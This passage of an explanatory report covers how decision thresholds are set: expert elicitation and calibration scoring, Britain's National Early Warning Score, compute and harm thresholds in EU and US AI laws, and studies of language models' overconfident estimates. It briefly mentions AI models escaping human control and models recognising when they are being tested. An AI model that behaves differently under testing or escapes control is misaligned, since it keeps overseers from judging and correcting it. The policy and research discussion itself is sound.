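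*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* recommends that experts do all this remotely to keep costs down, but the organisers still have to run two rounds and a discussion. The rescaling uses the expert's stated confidence without correcting it, so an overconfident expert's range will still be too narrow.

Cooke's classical model is the only one of the four that tests the experts. Each expert answers seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know, alongside the questions of interest. In the Brexit study, the seed questions were about past changes in food prices and the questions of interest were about future ones. Suitable seed questions are hard to find because they have to come from the experts' field, but the experts must not be able to simply remember the answers. As seed questions, a panel on the tank could estimate response times in past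 drills at other depots.

Organisers can also combine the protocols by having a panel that follows IDEA answer ten seed questions. The answers let them check the panel's ranges, whether or not they use the scores as weights.

### Scoring experts on seed questions

In the usual format of Cooke's model, an expert gives three values for each seed question. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the lowest value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities *p* of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. Over many questions, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the first range, 45% in the second, and so on.

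Let *N* be the number of seed questions and *s*ₖ the share of true answers that fell in range *k*. The calibration score is

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}\right)$$

The sum measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones, and an empty range contributes zero. The chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom converts that distance into a probability. *C* is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so a high score is good.

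Suppose the answers to ten seed questions fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the four ranges. The two outer ranges each contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or 0.069. The two inner ranges each contribute 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or −0.047. The total is 0.044, and multiplying it by 20 gives a statistic of 0.89. A chi-squared variable exceeds 0.89 about 83% of the time, so the expert scores 0.83. If the answers instead fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, the total is 0.751, the statistic is 15.0 and the score is about 0.002.

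Other patterns show what the score rewards:

| Answers in the four ranges | Inside the 90% interval | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10 of 10 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 8, 1 | 9 of 10 | 0.06 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 of 10 | 0.002 |

The expert in the fourth row has the right share of true values inside the 90% intervals but scores badly because nine of the ten true values were above the expert's middle estimates. An expert who consistently underestimates response times would produce this pattern, and underestimating is the dangerous error for the tank.

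An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide intervals, so the model also has an information score. For each seed question, the organisers take the smallest span that contains every expert's values and the true answer, then extend it by 10% at each end. If *r*ᵢₖ is the share of that span that range *k* covers on question *i*, the score is

$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_{ik}}$$

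An expert who spread the probability evenly over the span would have an information score of zero. If the span runs from 0 to 100, an expert who states 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who states 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

Each expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I*, except that experts whose calibration is below some minimum get no weight. Suppose the expert with the wide intervals has a calibration score of 0.83 and the one with the narrow intervals has a score of 0.002. Their products are about 0.19 and 0.002, so the first expert gets 99% of the weight. The second expert's information score is five times as high as the first's, but the first's calibration score is more than 400 times as high as the second's.

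The standard way to set the minimum is to try different values and keep the one that gives the combined distribution the highest product of calibration and information on the same seed questions.

### How overconfident experts are

Calleo recalculated the calibration scores of the 453 experts, and 75.1% scored below 0.05. About 5% would have scored that low if all the experts had been calibrated and the seed questions had been independent.

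That figure allows a rough estimate of the experts' hit rate, the share of their 90% intervals that contained the truth. The median study had ten seed questions. If every expert answers ten independent questions in the format above, has the same hit rate and errs equally often in each direction, the formula gives a 75% failure rate when the hit rate is about 50%. The actual experts differed from one another, some were biased in one direction, and 16 of the 45 studies asked for five values instead of three. The true hit rate could therefore be well away from 50%, though it was almost certainly far below 90%.

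The seed questions may explain some of the low scores, because their answers often depend on a shared cause. If a panel estimates alert counts on ten wards during the same winter, an unexpected flu outbreak makes everyone wrong on all ten. In one of Calleo's simulations, which used 20 strongly related seed questions, 25% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05. In three published studies of conflict and oil markets, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimates depended on how he modelled the relationship between questions.

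Overconfidence remains even after a generous allowance for this. When Calleo treated each study as having half as many seed questions, 52.5% of the experts still scored below 0.05. Anyone given a 90% range by an untested expert should therefore expect the truth to fall outside it much more often than one time in ten. If the range is for a physical limit, that is a reason to ask the expert how the true value could lie beyond the unsafe end, and to widen the range if the expert can think of a way.

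### Whether performance weighting beats equal weighting

Roger Cooke, who devised the model, and Louis Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 studies, and performance weights did better in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that Cooke and Goossens judged the results by the same formula that produced the weights, and on the same seed questions. A fair test has to use questions that played no part in setting the weights.

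*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) came closer to one, using the same collection of studies. It left out each seed question in turn, set Cooke's weights from the others, and scored the resulting prediction by the probability it gave to the true answer. The test was meant to show the merits of a new Bayesian way of combining experts, which did better than each of its three rivals on most questions. Its advantage was smallest against Cooke's weights, larger against equal weights, and largest against a randomly chosen expert. This suggests that performance weighting did better than equal weighting, though the study wasn't designed to compare them.

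*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) looked at later studies, in which 530 experts had answered 580 seed questions. The baseline was the plain average of the experts' middle estimates. Averaging their whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median was 46% better than the baseline, and using performance weights instead was 65% better than the baseline. Most of the gain therefore came from asking for distributions and averaging them with equal weights, which requires no seed questions.

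Critics also doubt that a few seed questions can distinguish good experts from lucky ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports an argument by Bolger and Rowe that ten are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The scoring formula partly supports this objection. If an expert's 90% intervals are half as wide as they should be, they contain the truth about 59% of the time. On ten independent questions, such an expert would score below 0.05 only slightly more than half the time. With 30 independent questions, Calleo's simulations detected this expert in 96% of cases.

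The reply is that the differences between experts are too large and consistent to be luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) tested in each of 49 studies whether the differences were random. They estimate that someone who concluded that the differences were real in all 49 would be wrong in about ten. So the experts in most panels probably did differ in skill, but in any single panel the organisers may be weighting experts by differences that are due to chance.

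Calleo's simulations suggest that performance weights work better without a minimum score than with the standard one. He gave panels of eight simulated experts 20 seed questions, then tested their combined distributions on 40 new ones. Under Cooke's original scoring, performance weights with no minimum score gave a prediction error 16% to 19% lower than equal weights did. With the minimum chosen in the standard way, the error ranged from about 6% lower to 1% higher than with equal weights. That procedure gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts, so the panel lost the advantage of having several opinions. Several of the simulated experts were miscalibrated by design, which favours any method that can identify them.

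Equal weights are a reasonable default for a hospital or plant that is setting one threshold. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation* cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. Seed questions are still worth using if the organisers can find them, because they can reveal that everyone's intervals are too narrow, a problem no weighting can fix. If the true answers to six of ten seed questions fall outside most people's intervals, the organisers know not to rely on the panel's ranges for the threshold.

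### Asking for a cost ratio

A cost ratio has no true value to compare an answer with, so seed questions can't help. The main protection is to ask in more than one way and see whether the answers agree.

The direct way is to ask experts, "How many unneeded visits would you accept to reach one more deteriorating patient in time?" They can answer quickly, but few have thought in those terms, and they may just give a familiar number.

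One indirect way is to have the director choose between complete outcomes. On the ward, moving from cut-off B to cut-off A means 78 more unneeded visits a day and six more patients reached. If the director would accept that exchange, their ratio is at least 13; otherwise the ratio is lower. The organisers can then change the number of visits until the director finds the choice difficult. This takes longer, but the director sees how the number would affect the ward.

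Another way is to show experts patients with different predicted risks and ask which ones a nurse should visit. If the answer changes from no to yes at a risk of 8%, the implied ratio is 92 to 8, or 11.5. Doctors make such decisions every day, so this question may feel the most natural to them. But their answers can also reflect habit, fear of complaints or how busy the ward is, which should not count toward the harm of a miss.

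The organisers can also tell the panel what ratio the ward's current threshold implies. A threshold of 3% implies a ratio of about 32, and panel members who reject that figure have a reason to change the threshold.

Anchoring, the tendency to answer close to a number already mentioned, can distort all of these answers. A chair who opens with "Is 5% about right?" is likely to get answers near 5%. To measure the effect, the organisers can start half the panel at two visits per patient and raise the number until they refuse. They can start the other half at 100 and lower it until they accept. If the first half stops at 8 and the second at 25, the panel's answer is a range of 8 to 25, since a single figure would not show how much the starting point mattered.

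Round numbers are another problem. Lengerich and colleagues found that medical guidelines tend to use memorable figures, and panel members probably do too. Rounding matters much more at low probabilities. Saying 2% instead of 1% cuts the ratio from 99 to 49, while the step from 20% to 21% barely changes it. People asked for a ratio are likely to choose 10, 50 or 100, which correspond to thresholds of 9.1%, 2.0% and 1.0%. Asking for both a probability and a ratio exposes the rounding. A person who answers "5%" and "100 times as bad" has given two thresholds that differ by a factor of five, and should see both before choosing.

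A range of 8 to 25 still includes the break-even ratio of 13, but the director can compare the harm from being wrong in each direction. If the ratio is 8, cut-off A does 130 units of harm a day and B does 100, so choosing A adds 30. If it is 25, A does 198 and B does 270, so choosing B adds 72. The expected harm is therefore lower with A unless the director thinks the lower ratios are much more likely, though the ward still needs the nurses to run it.

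### How a panel set the trigger scores for British hospitals

A panel designed the National Early Warning Score, a threshold system, for use in practice. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* (2012) describes how. Hospitals in the National Health Service were using many different scores to detect deteriorating patients, and the College wanted a single one. It formed a working party of 19 people, mostly doctors and nurses, but also including an ambulance representative and a safety engineer from its patient network.

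The score gives 0 to 3 points for each of six measurements: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, systolic blood pressure, pulse and level of consciousness. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets two more points. A patient with a breathing rate of 22 (two points), a pulse of 95, an oxygen saturation of 95% and a temperature of 38.5°C (one point each) would score 5.

The working party decided that a total of 5 or 6 should bring a doctor or nurse to the bedside for an urgent review, and 7 or more for an emergency one. It did not follow any of the four protocols. Members met in small groups, looked at existing systems and a review of 33 of them, and sent drafts to outside organisations for comment. The report describes much discussion of the triggers but gives no individual estimates or ranges.

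The panel had a good deal of data, including 198,755 rounds of observations from 35,585 patient episodes at a hospital trust in Portsmouth. Patients died within 24 hours of about 1% of these rounds. The score had an area under the curve of 0.89, meaning that a round followed by death had a higher score than one not followed by death about 89% of the time. The panel had built the score by slightly adjusting an earlier one, ViEWS, whose developers had used the same database, so this was not a fully independent test. The report also discloses that the member who provided the data had a family financial interest in the company that helped develop the system for collecting it.

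A second analysis covered a year of observations in three settings and counted how often each trigger would have led to an alert:

| Trigger | Acute medical unit | Medical wards | Surgical wards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 28% | 27% | 16% |
| 5 or more | about 20% | about 20% | about 10% |
| 7 or more | about 10% | about 10% | about 4% |

There were about 562,000 rounds of observations in the year, so raising the trigger from 4 to 5 would have avoided roughly 100 alerts a day. A typical older score with a trigger of 4 would have alerted on only 10%, 8% and 3% of rounds. Even with a trigger of 5, the new score meant considerably more work than hospitals were used to. The panel accepted this because it expected earlier reviews of sick patients and better discrimination.

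The panel also decided, based on clinical opinion rather than the data, that a score of 3 on any single measurement should trigger an urgent review, whatever the total. Members thought nobody could safely ignore, for example, a breathing rate of 8. The alert rates in the table count only totals, so this rule produces additional alerts.

The report does not state how many unneeded reviews the panel would accept to avoid missing one death, although the choice of 5 over 4 as the trigger implies an answer. The panel could have worked it out, because the Portsmouth database held both scores and deaths. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that patients had died after 0.5% of the rounds that scored exactly 4. Not triggering a review after those rounds would then imply that a missed death was no worse than 199 unneeded reviews. Some members might have wanted a lower trigger if they had seen that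 figure. Others could have replied that a review prevents only some deaths and that staff had other patients to see. The panel had no measurements of how many deaths a review prevents, and it recognised that nobody could judge the score properly without controlling for how well hospitals responded to it.

The working party called its score a first version and recommended further evaluation. Five years later, the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) reported that studies had validated a score of 5 or more as a sign that a patient with an infection was at risk of deteriorating from sepsis. Users had also submitted evidence about patients with chronic lung disease, who often have low oxygen levels even when stable. The original working party had expected some of these patients to trigger alerts and had considered that acceptable, but the review group changed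 how the score treats their oxygen levels.

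## How the numbers in AI laws and developers' safety frameworks were chosen

Lawmakers have based thresholds for the most capable AI models more on ease of measurement and political bargaining than on data about harm. The panel behind the National Early Warning Score could check its triggers against nearly 200,000 rounds of observations, but lawmakers have no such records because the disasters they want to prevent have almost never happened.

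### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. Developers of such models have to meet stricter requirements, and those who sign the accompanying code of practice also agree to estimate and model the risks.

Developers can work out the figure before training starts. A common approximation is

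$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵, and the stricter rules apply. The extra text would barely change what the model can do, so the threshold can only identify models that deserve a closer look.

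The EU figure dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The European Commission can change the number without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to doing so, although tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months. A regulation amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that it did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models.

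Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a model trained with 10²⁵ operations today can do more than one trained with 10²⁵ in 2023. The threshold would therefore have to fall to cover every model above a fixed level of ability, but it would have to rise as developers spend more on training if it were meant to pick out only the few most advanced models.

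California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is meant for the most advanced models. It sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used 10²⁶. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition of these models. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour basing the threshold on compute rather than on any measure of danger.

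The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law's preamble, legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, although those companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future. The revenue threshold therefore reflects a developer's ability to afford compliance rather than the danger of its models.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

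SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk numerically, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would meet the casualty threshold, although people often shorten it to 50 deaths, as Jackson and colleagues do. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from human control.

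The number of people in the threshold changed while the bill was before the legislature. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version gives more than 100 people, and its analysis of the September 2025 version gives more than 50. New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* contains the original figures, which an amendment signed in March 2026 replaced.

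| Version | People killed or seriously injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California, earlier bill | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| California, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York, original act | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| New York, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, also uses California's figures of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The original version had the same operations threshold, but paired it with a computing cost of more than $100 million and had no revenue test. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the amendment brought the act closer to California's law, so the two states' matching harm and revenue figures are not independent evidence for those numbers. The amended act takes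 effect on 1 January 2027.

California's preamble gives no reason for either harm figure. If legislators considered the two limits equally serious, they were equating one death or serious injury with $20 million in damage. The equivalent was $10 million under the earlier bill. Legislators probably never made this comparison, but anyone defending the numbers would need to make it.

The harm figures also come without a probability, so one developer could treat a one-in-a-million chance of such an incident as "material" while another ignored anything below 1%. Both states let large developers define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but require them to publish those thresholds in a safety framework and follow it. In New York, penalties for not following the framework can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. Both laws share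 a weakness, because a company can lower its legal risk by writing its thresholds vaguely.

The duties are more definite once harm has occurred. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger. California's yearly review covers the definitions based on compute and revenue but not the definition of catastrophic risk, so the 50-person figure could go unexamined for years. In New York, the office in charge of the act can recommend changes to any part of it each year from 2028.

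### Why set a risk threshold first

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold for deciding when an AI model needs more safety measures. A compute threshold applies to the number of calculations used in training. A capability threshold applies to what the model can do, such as carrying out most of a cyberattack unaided. A risk threshold applies to the likelihood and severity of harm. An example could be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a set number of percentage points.

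Other industries regularly use risk thresholds. British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year, and broadly acceptable if the risk is below 1 in a million. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The American state laws contain only part of a risk threshold, because they specify the severity of a harm but not its likelihood.

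Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are the right basis in principle, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for a company to base decisions on them alone. They propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then model how a capability could lead to harm, and look for the level of capability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests its models against it. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures a plant needs.

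To illustrate the modelling step with invented numbers, suppose 100 criminal groups a year attempt a billion-dollar cyberattack and each has a 0.05% chance of success. That gives an average of one successful attack every 20 years. If society will tolerate one every ten years, and the number of groups stays the same, AI could double each group's chance of success to 0.1% without exceeding that limit. The capability threshold is then whatever test result indicates a doubling. But if AI makes such attacks look easy and another 100 groups try, successful attacks will reach the tolerated rate even if no group's chance of success has improved. The same tolerated risk can therefore give very different capability thresholds, depending on how many groups the analysts expect to try.

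Starting from risk makes a company say how much harm it would accept before it knows how its new model performs, when it has less reason to choose a convenient answer. It can also direct safety spending to where it reduces risk most, and it lets a company replace a safety measure with a better one without changing the goal. But nobody can estimate these risks well, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to estimate them low. Someone also has to decide how to weigh benefits and the cost of safeguards against possible deaths.

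A low estimate would also distort any capability threshold derived from it. But to derive the threshold, the company has to commit to an estimate early, and outsiders can then criticise it. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, and that regulators are the most legitimate people to set the thresholds.

### "Meaningful uplift" or a number

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Companies have since published safety frameworks, but Jackson and colleagues find that the thresholds in them are mostly stated in words or tied to capabilities. A typical phrase is "meaningful uplift", where uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model's help than without it. Jackson and colleagues think the phrase describes the concern correctly but is too imprecise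 to enforce consistently.

Suppose a developer asks 80 beginners to attempt a harmless task that resembles part of an attack, and gives half of them access to its model. Eight of the 40 people without the model succeed, compared with 16 of the 40 with it. The success rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from almost zero to almost 40 percentage points. Honest evaluators could therefore disagree about whether the result shows meaningful uplift or is inconclusive.

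A numeric rule such as "add safeguards if the success rate rises by 15 points" would settle this argument only if it also specified which figure to compare with 15. The measured increase of 20 points is above the threshold, but the lower end of the interval is far below it. A cautious rule would use the upper end, so that a developer could not avoid the safeguards by running a small trial. Halving the width of the interval would take about 320 participants.

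Opponents of numbers can argue that a developer may improve its score on a test without making its model safer. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. Tests also go out of date. Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on worried about models reaching the top of benchmarks and recognising when they are being tested. A benchmark score of 60% may therefore mean nothing a year later, while a phrase like "meaningful uplift" remains usable.

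These are good reasons to keep a benchmark score out of a law, but not out of a company's framework. The company can keep the phrase as a statement of purpose, name the test and the number it currently uses to represent it, and publish any change with a reason. California already requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days. A number for the overall risk is harder to defend, because nobody can yet check whether the estimate behind it is accurate to within a factor of ten.

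### What 166 experts agreed on

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) collected the largest body of opinion on these questions in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which Oxford's AI governance group published. In September and October 2024, they invited 379 people, 268 from an OECD expert network and the rest AI researchers from outside it, and 166 responded. Respondents rated 98 statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, or could answer "I don't know". They could also skip any statement, and the number of answers fell from about 160 on the first question to about 113 on the last. A separate public consultation collected views from outside this group.

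Participants in Schuett and colleagues' survey generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different decisions need different types of threshold. They wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify, that governments can enforce, and that allow for uncertainty. They also wanted companies to announce when a model exceeds a threshold. The survey asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, but Schuett and colleagues don't list this among the points of agreement.

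Some participants liked thresholds based on training compute because compute is easy to measure and verify, while others thought developers could get around them and that they would soon become ineffective. Most agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. Participants also disagreed about how many tiers of threshold there should be and what companies should do after exceeding one, beyond reporting it.

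The most important disagreement was over how to justify a particular threshold. Experts want thresholds to be justified, but they reached no consensus on the possible grounds listed in the survey, including cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion, public preferences, limits from other industries and studies of human uplift.

The survey may also overstate support for thresholds. Schuett and colleagues never asked participants directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied it. Some participants volunteered doubts. The answers also date from 2024, when evaluators had less experience testing models against such thresholds.

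The Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set out to develop AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. Such a guarantee has to specify how much risk is acceptable. That is a value judgement, and ARIA planned to have stakeholders deliberate on it so that engineers would not have to make it for them.

### From a tolerated risk to a test result

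Even if everyone accepts a tolerated level of risk, a developer still has to work out which test result should stop a release. In earlier work that the workshop paper summarises, Krystal Jackson and co-authors proposed using a Bayesian network to connect test results to the tolerated risk for AI-enabled cyberattacks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table giving the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes.

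Here is a small invented network, in which the chance of a serious attack depends on the model's ability and on the defences it would meet:

| Model's ability | Defences | Chance of a serious attack in a year |
|---|---|---|
| High | Weak | 8% |
| High | Strong | 2% |
| Low | Weak | 2% |
| Low | Strong | 1% |

Suppose defences are equally likely to be weak or strong. The yearly risk is then 5% for a high-ability model and 1.5% for a low-ability one. Before testing, the developer gives its new model a 20% chance of having high ability. Suppose also that 80% of high-ability models and 10% of low-ability models pass the test. If the new model passes, the chance that it has high ability rises to 67%, and the yearly risk is 3.8%. If it fails, the yearly risk is 1.7%. If the developer tolerates a yearly risk of 3%, it therefore pauses the release when the model passes the test.

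The developer can also use the network to judge whether a safeguard is good enough. If helping potential targets improve their security cuts the chance of weak defences from 50% to 20%, the risk after a pass drops to 2.5%, which is low enough for the release to go ahead.

However, the result depends heavily on figures that experts have to guess. If the 8% in the table were 4%, the risk after a pass would be 2.5% even with the original defences, and the trigger would disappear. The proposal acknowledges that such estimates are hard to get right where historical data are sparse. The experts in Cooke's studies were overconfident even in fields with known answers to test them on, which suggests that the errors could be large.

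The proposal has two other limits, which its authors also acknowledge. The tables can grow exponentially with the number of causes. An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs eight rows, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent defenders responding to attacks and attackers responding to better defences.

Murray and colleagues avoid some of this complexity by modelling a few attack scenarios step by step. Their method gives a range for the yearly damage in each scenario, but it can miss attacks that nobody thought to include. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which kind of model suits which AI risk, even though the EU's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" methods.

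Better data would help either approach but is hard to get. Benchmarks measure a model's abilities but not how often people will misuse them. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether attackers used AI. As more attackers use AI, attacks without it will also become harder to find for a baseline, so trials with recruited participants may be the only way to measure uplift. However, each trial covers only the task its participants are given, so many of the other probabilities still have to come from expert panels. These panels are slow and expensive to run, so Murray and colleagues have also tried giving the experts' questions to language models.

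## Asking language models to estimate unknown quantities

A language model can answer an expert panel's questions in minutes. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used one to repeat a published study of cybersecurity experts in five minutes for $1.69. A human panel that goes through three rounds typically takes three to four months. At a few dollars a study, a hospital or plant could get an estimate of every unknown quantity that a threshold depends on.

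A useful answer contains a best estimate and a range showing how far off that estimate could be. Models' best estimates are fairly good on many subjects, but their ranges are usually much too narrow. This is a serious weakness because thresholds often depend on the range, as the fuel tank's alarm level did.

### Best estimates

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, University of Zagreb, 2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about personality, health and jobs, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The researchers calculated the true answers from raw data, so a model couldn't repeat a published figure.

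Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were among the most accurate, with median errors of 16% to 24% of the true value. If the true figure is 40%, an error of 23% means an answer of about 31% or 49%, which is good enough for a rough first calculation. The smallest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-nano, had median errors of 78% to 93%.

Accuracy also depended on the subject. Hobor and colleagues compared the models' estimates with a rule that always answers 50%. The models were closer to the truth on 89% of the personality questions but on only 61% of those from an American health survey. On the health questions, their median answer was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. For conditions that affect fewer than one person in five, the models beat the 50% rule 97.5% of the time, but any answer below 50% would have done so. For conditions that affect more than half of people, they beat it only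 58% of the time. A hospital that asked a model how common a danger is could get a figure that is much too low and plan for too few alerts.

Most of the models can be set to spend more or less effort reasoning before they answer, but more effort did not consistently improve accuracy. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium, and high effort reduced it little further. DeepSeek-Reasoner appeared to do best at low effort, with a median error of 6%. However, at that setting it used up its reasoning allowance on 89% of the questions without giving a valid answer, and the questions it did answer were probably easier.

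In a small trial, letting four models search the web had mixed effects on their estimates. Median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by about half for GPT-5.2, though this could have been chance, and showed no clear change for Gemini 3 Flash. Hobor and colleagues suggest that searching disrupts models that already have good knowledge of a subject. The design of the questions may also have contributed, because nobody had published the exact answers. A search could return only figures for similar groups or different years, and the models may have relied on those too much. The trial therefore doesn't show that searching is harmful when the exact figure is available.

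### Intervals that miss the truth

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and for 95% intervals it should be 95%. In the Zagreb study, coverage ranged from 9% to 44%, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 43% and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 10%. More reasoning effort made the intervals wider, but the improvement in coverage was too small to distinguish from chance. Since larger models did better, newer ones may do better still, but they would need to improve a great deal to reach 95%.

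OpenEstimate, a benchmark that Marzoev, Andreas and Ross published in 2026, gave similar results. In this benchmark, models give probability distributions for real-world quantities. Hobor and colleagues report that the six leading models tested were often inaccurate and overconfident. Changing how the researchers asked for the distributions helped modestly, while changing the reasoning effort made little difference.

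Asking a model for a higher level of confidence does little to make its intervals contain the true answer more often. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, a test built from science competition questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answer to each is a power of ten (10¹³ for the pennies). On 500 questions, 99% intervals from small, inexpensive OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models contained the true answer only 65% of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave intervals that contained it 63% of the time when asked for 90% confidence, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%.

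Epstein and colleagues propose that models have a "perception tunnel", meaning that a model has the information to form a reasonable distribution for the answer, but each time it replies it uses only a slice of that distribution as if it were the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 90% interval covers 0.90 × 65%, or 59%, a 95% interval covers 62%, and a 99% interval covers 64%. These figures are close to GPT-4o-mini's results, but they are weak evidence for the tunnel because a model that gave roughly the same interval whatever the requested confidence would produce much the same pattern.

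The hypothesis suggests a remedy. If each reply uses a different slice of the model's distribution, a user can ask for a 90% interval many times, then take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. In theory this recovers the full distribution, but it can't help if the whole distribution is in the wrong place. The researchers also skipped the interval and read the probability that GPT-4o-mini assigned to each possible answer. Ranges built from those probabilities had coverage of 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels, a large improvement. The other two companies did not reveal enough of these probabilities to repeat the test.

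Part of the overconfidence may come from the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models before and after this training and found that it made their confidence less reliable. The chat versions were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers asked. A user could therefore paste a model's estimate into a new conversation as someone else's and ask how likely it is to be right. These experiments used multiple-choice questions, so this method may not work as well for intervals.

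### Correcting an interval with past errors

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on questions with known answers to widen its intervals. Suppose a hospital is considering an automatic alert for patients who develop a fever after surgery. It counts a miss as five times as bad as an unneeded alert, so the cost-ratio formula supports the alert if at least 17% of these patients will deteriorate. A model estimates 20%, with a 95% interval of 18% to 22%. The hospital can correct that interval as follows:

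1. Find questions of the same kind with known answers, such as what share of patients deteriorated in other groups. Say the hospital finds 39.
2. Ask the model each question in the same form as the real one, and record its estimate and 95% interval.
3. Divide each error by the width of the model's interval. If the model answered 30%, with an interval of 27% to 33%, and the truth was 42%, the error is 12 points and the width is 6, so the ratio is 2.
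4. Put the 39 ratios in order and take the 38th smallest. Suppose it is 2.5.
5. Multiply the width of the new interval by 2.5 and go that far in each direction from the estimate. The width is 4 points, so the corrected interval runs 10 points each way, from 10% to 30%.

The original interval lay entirely above 17% and seemed to settle the matter. The corrected one includes 17%, so the hospital needs better evidence.

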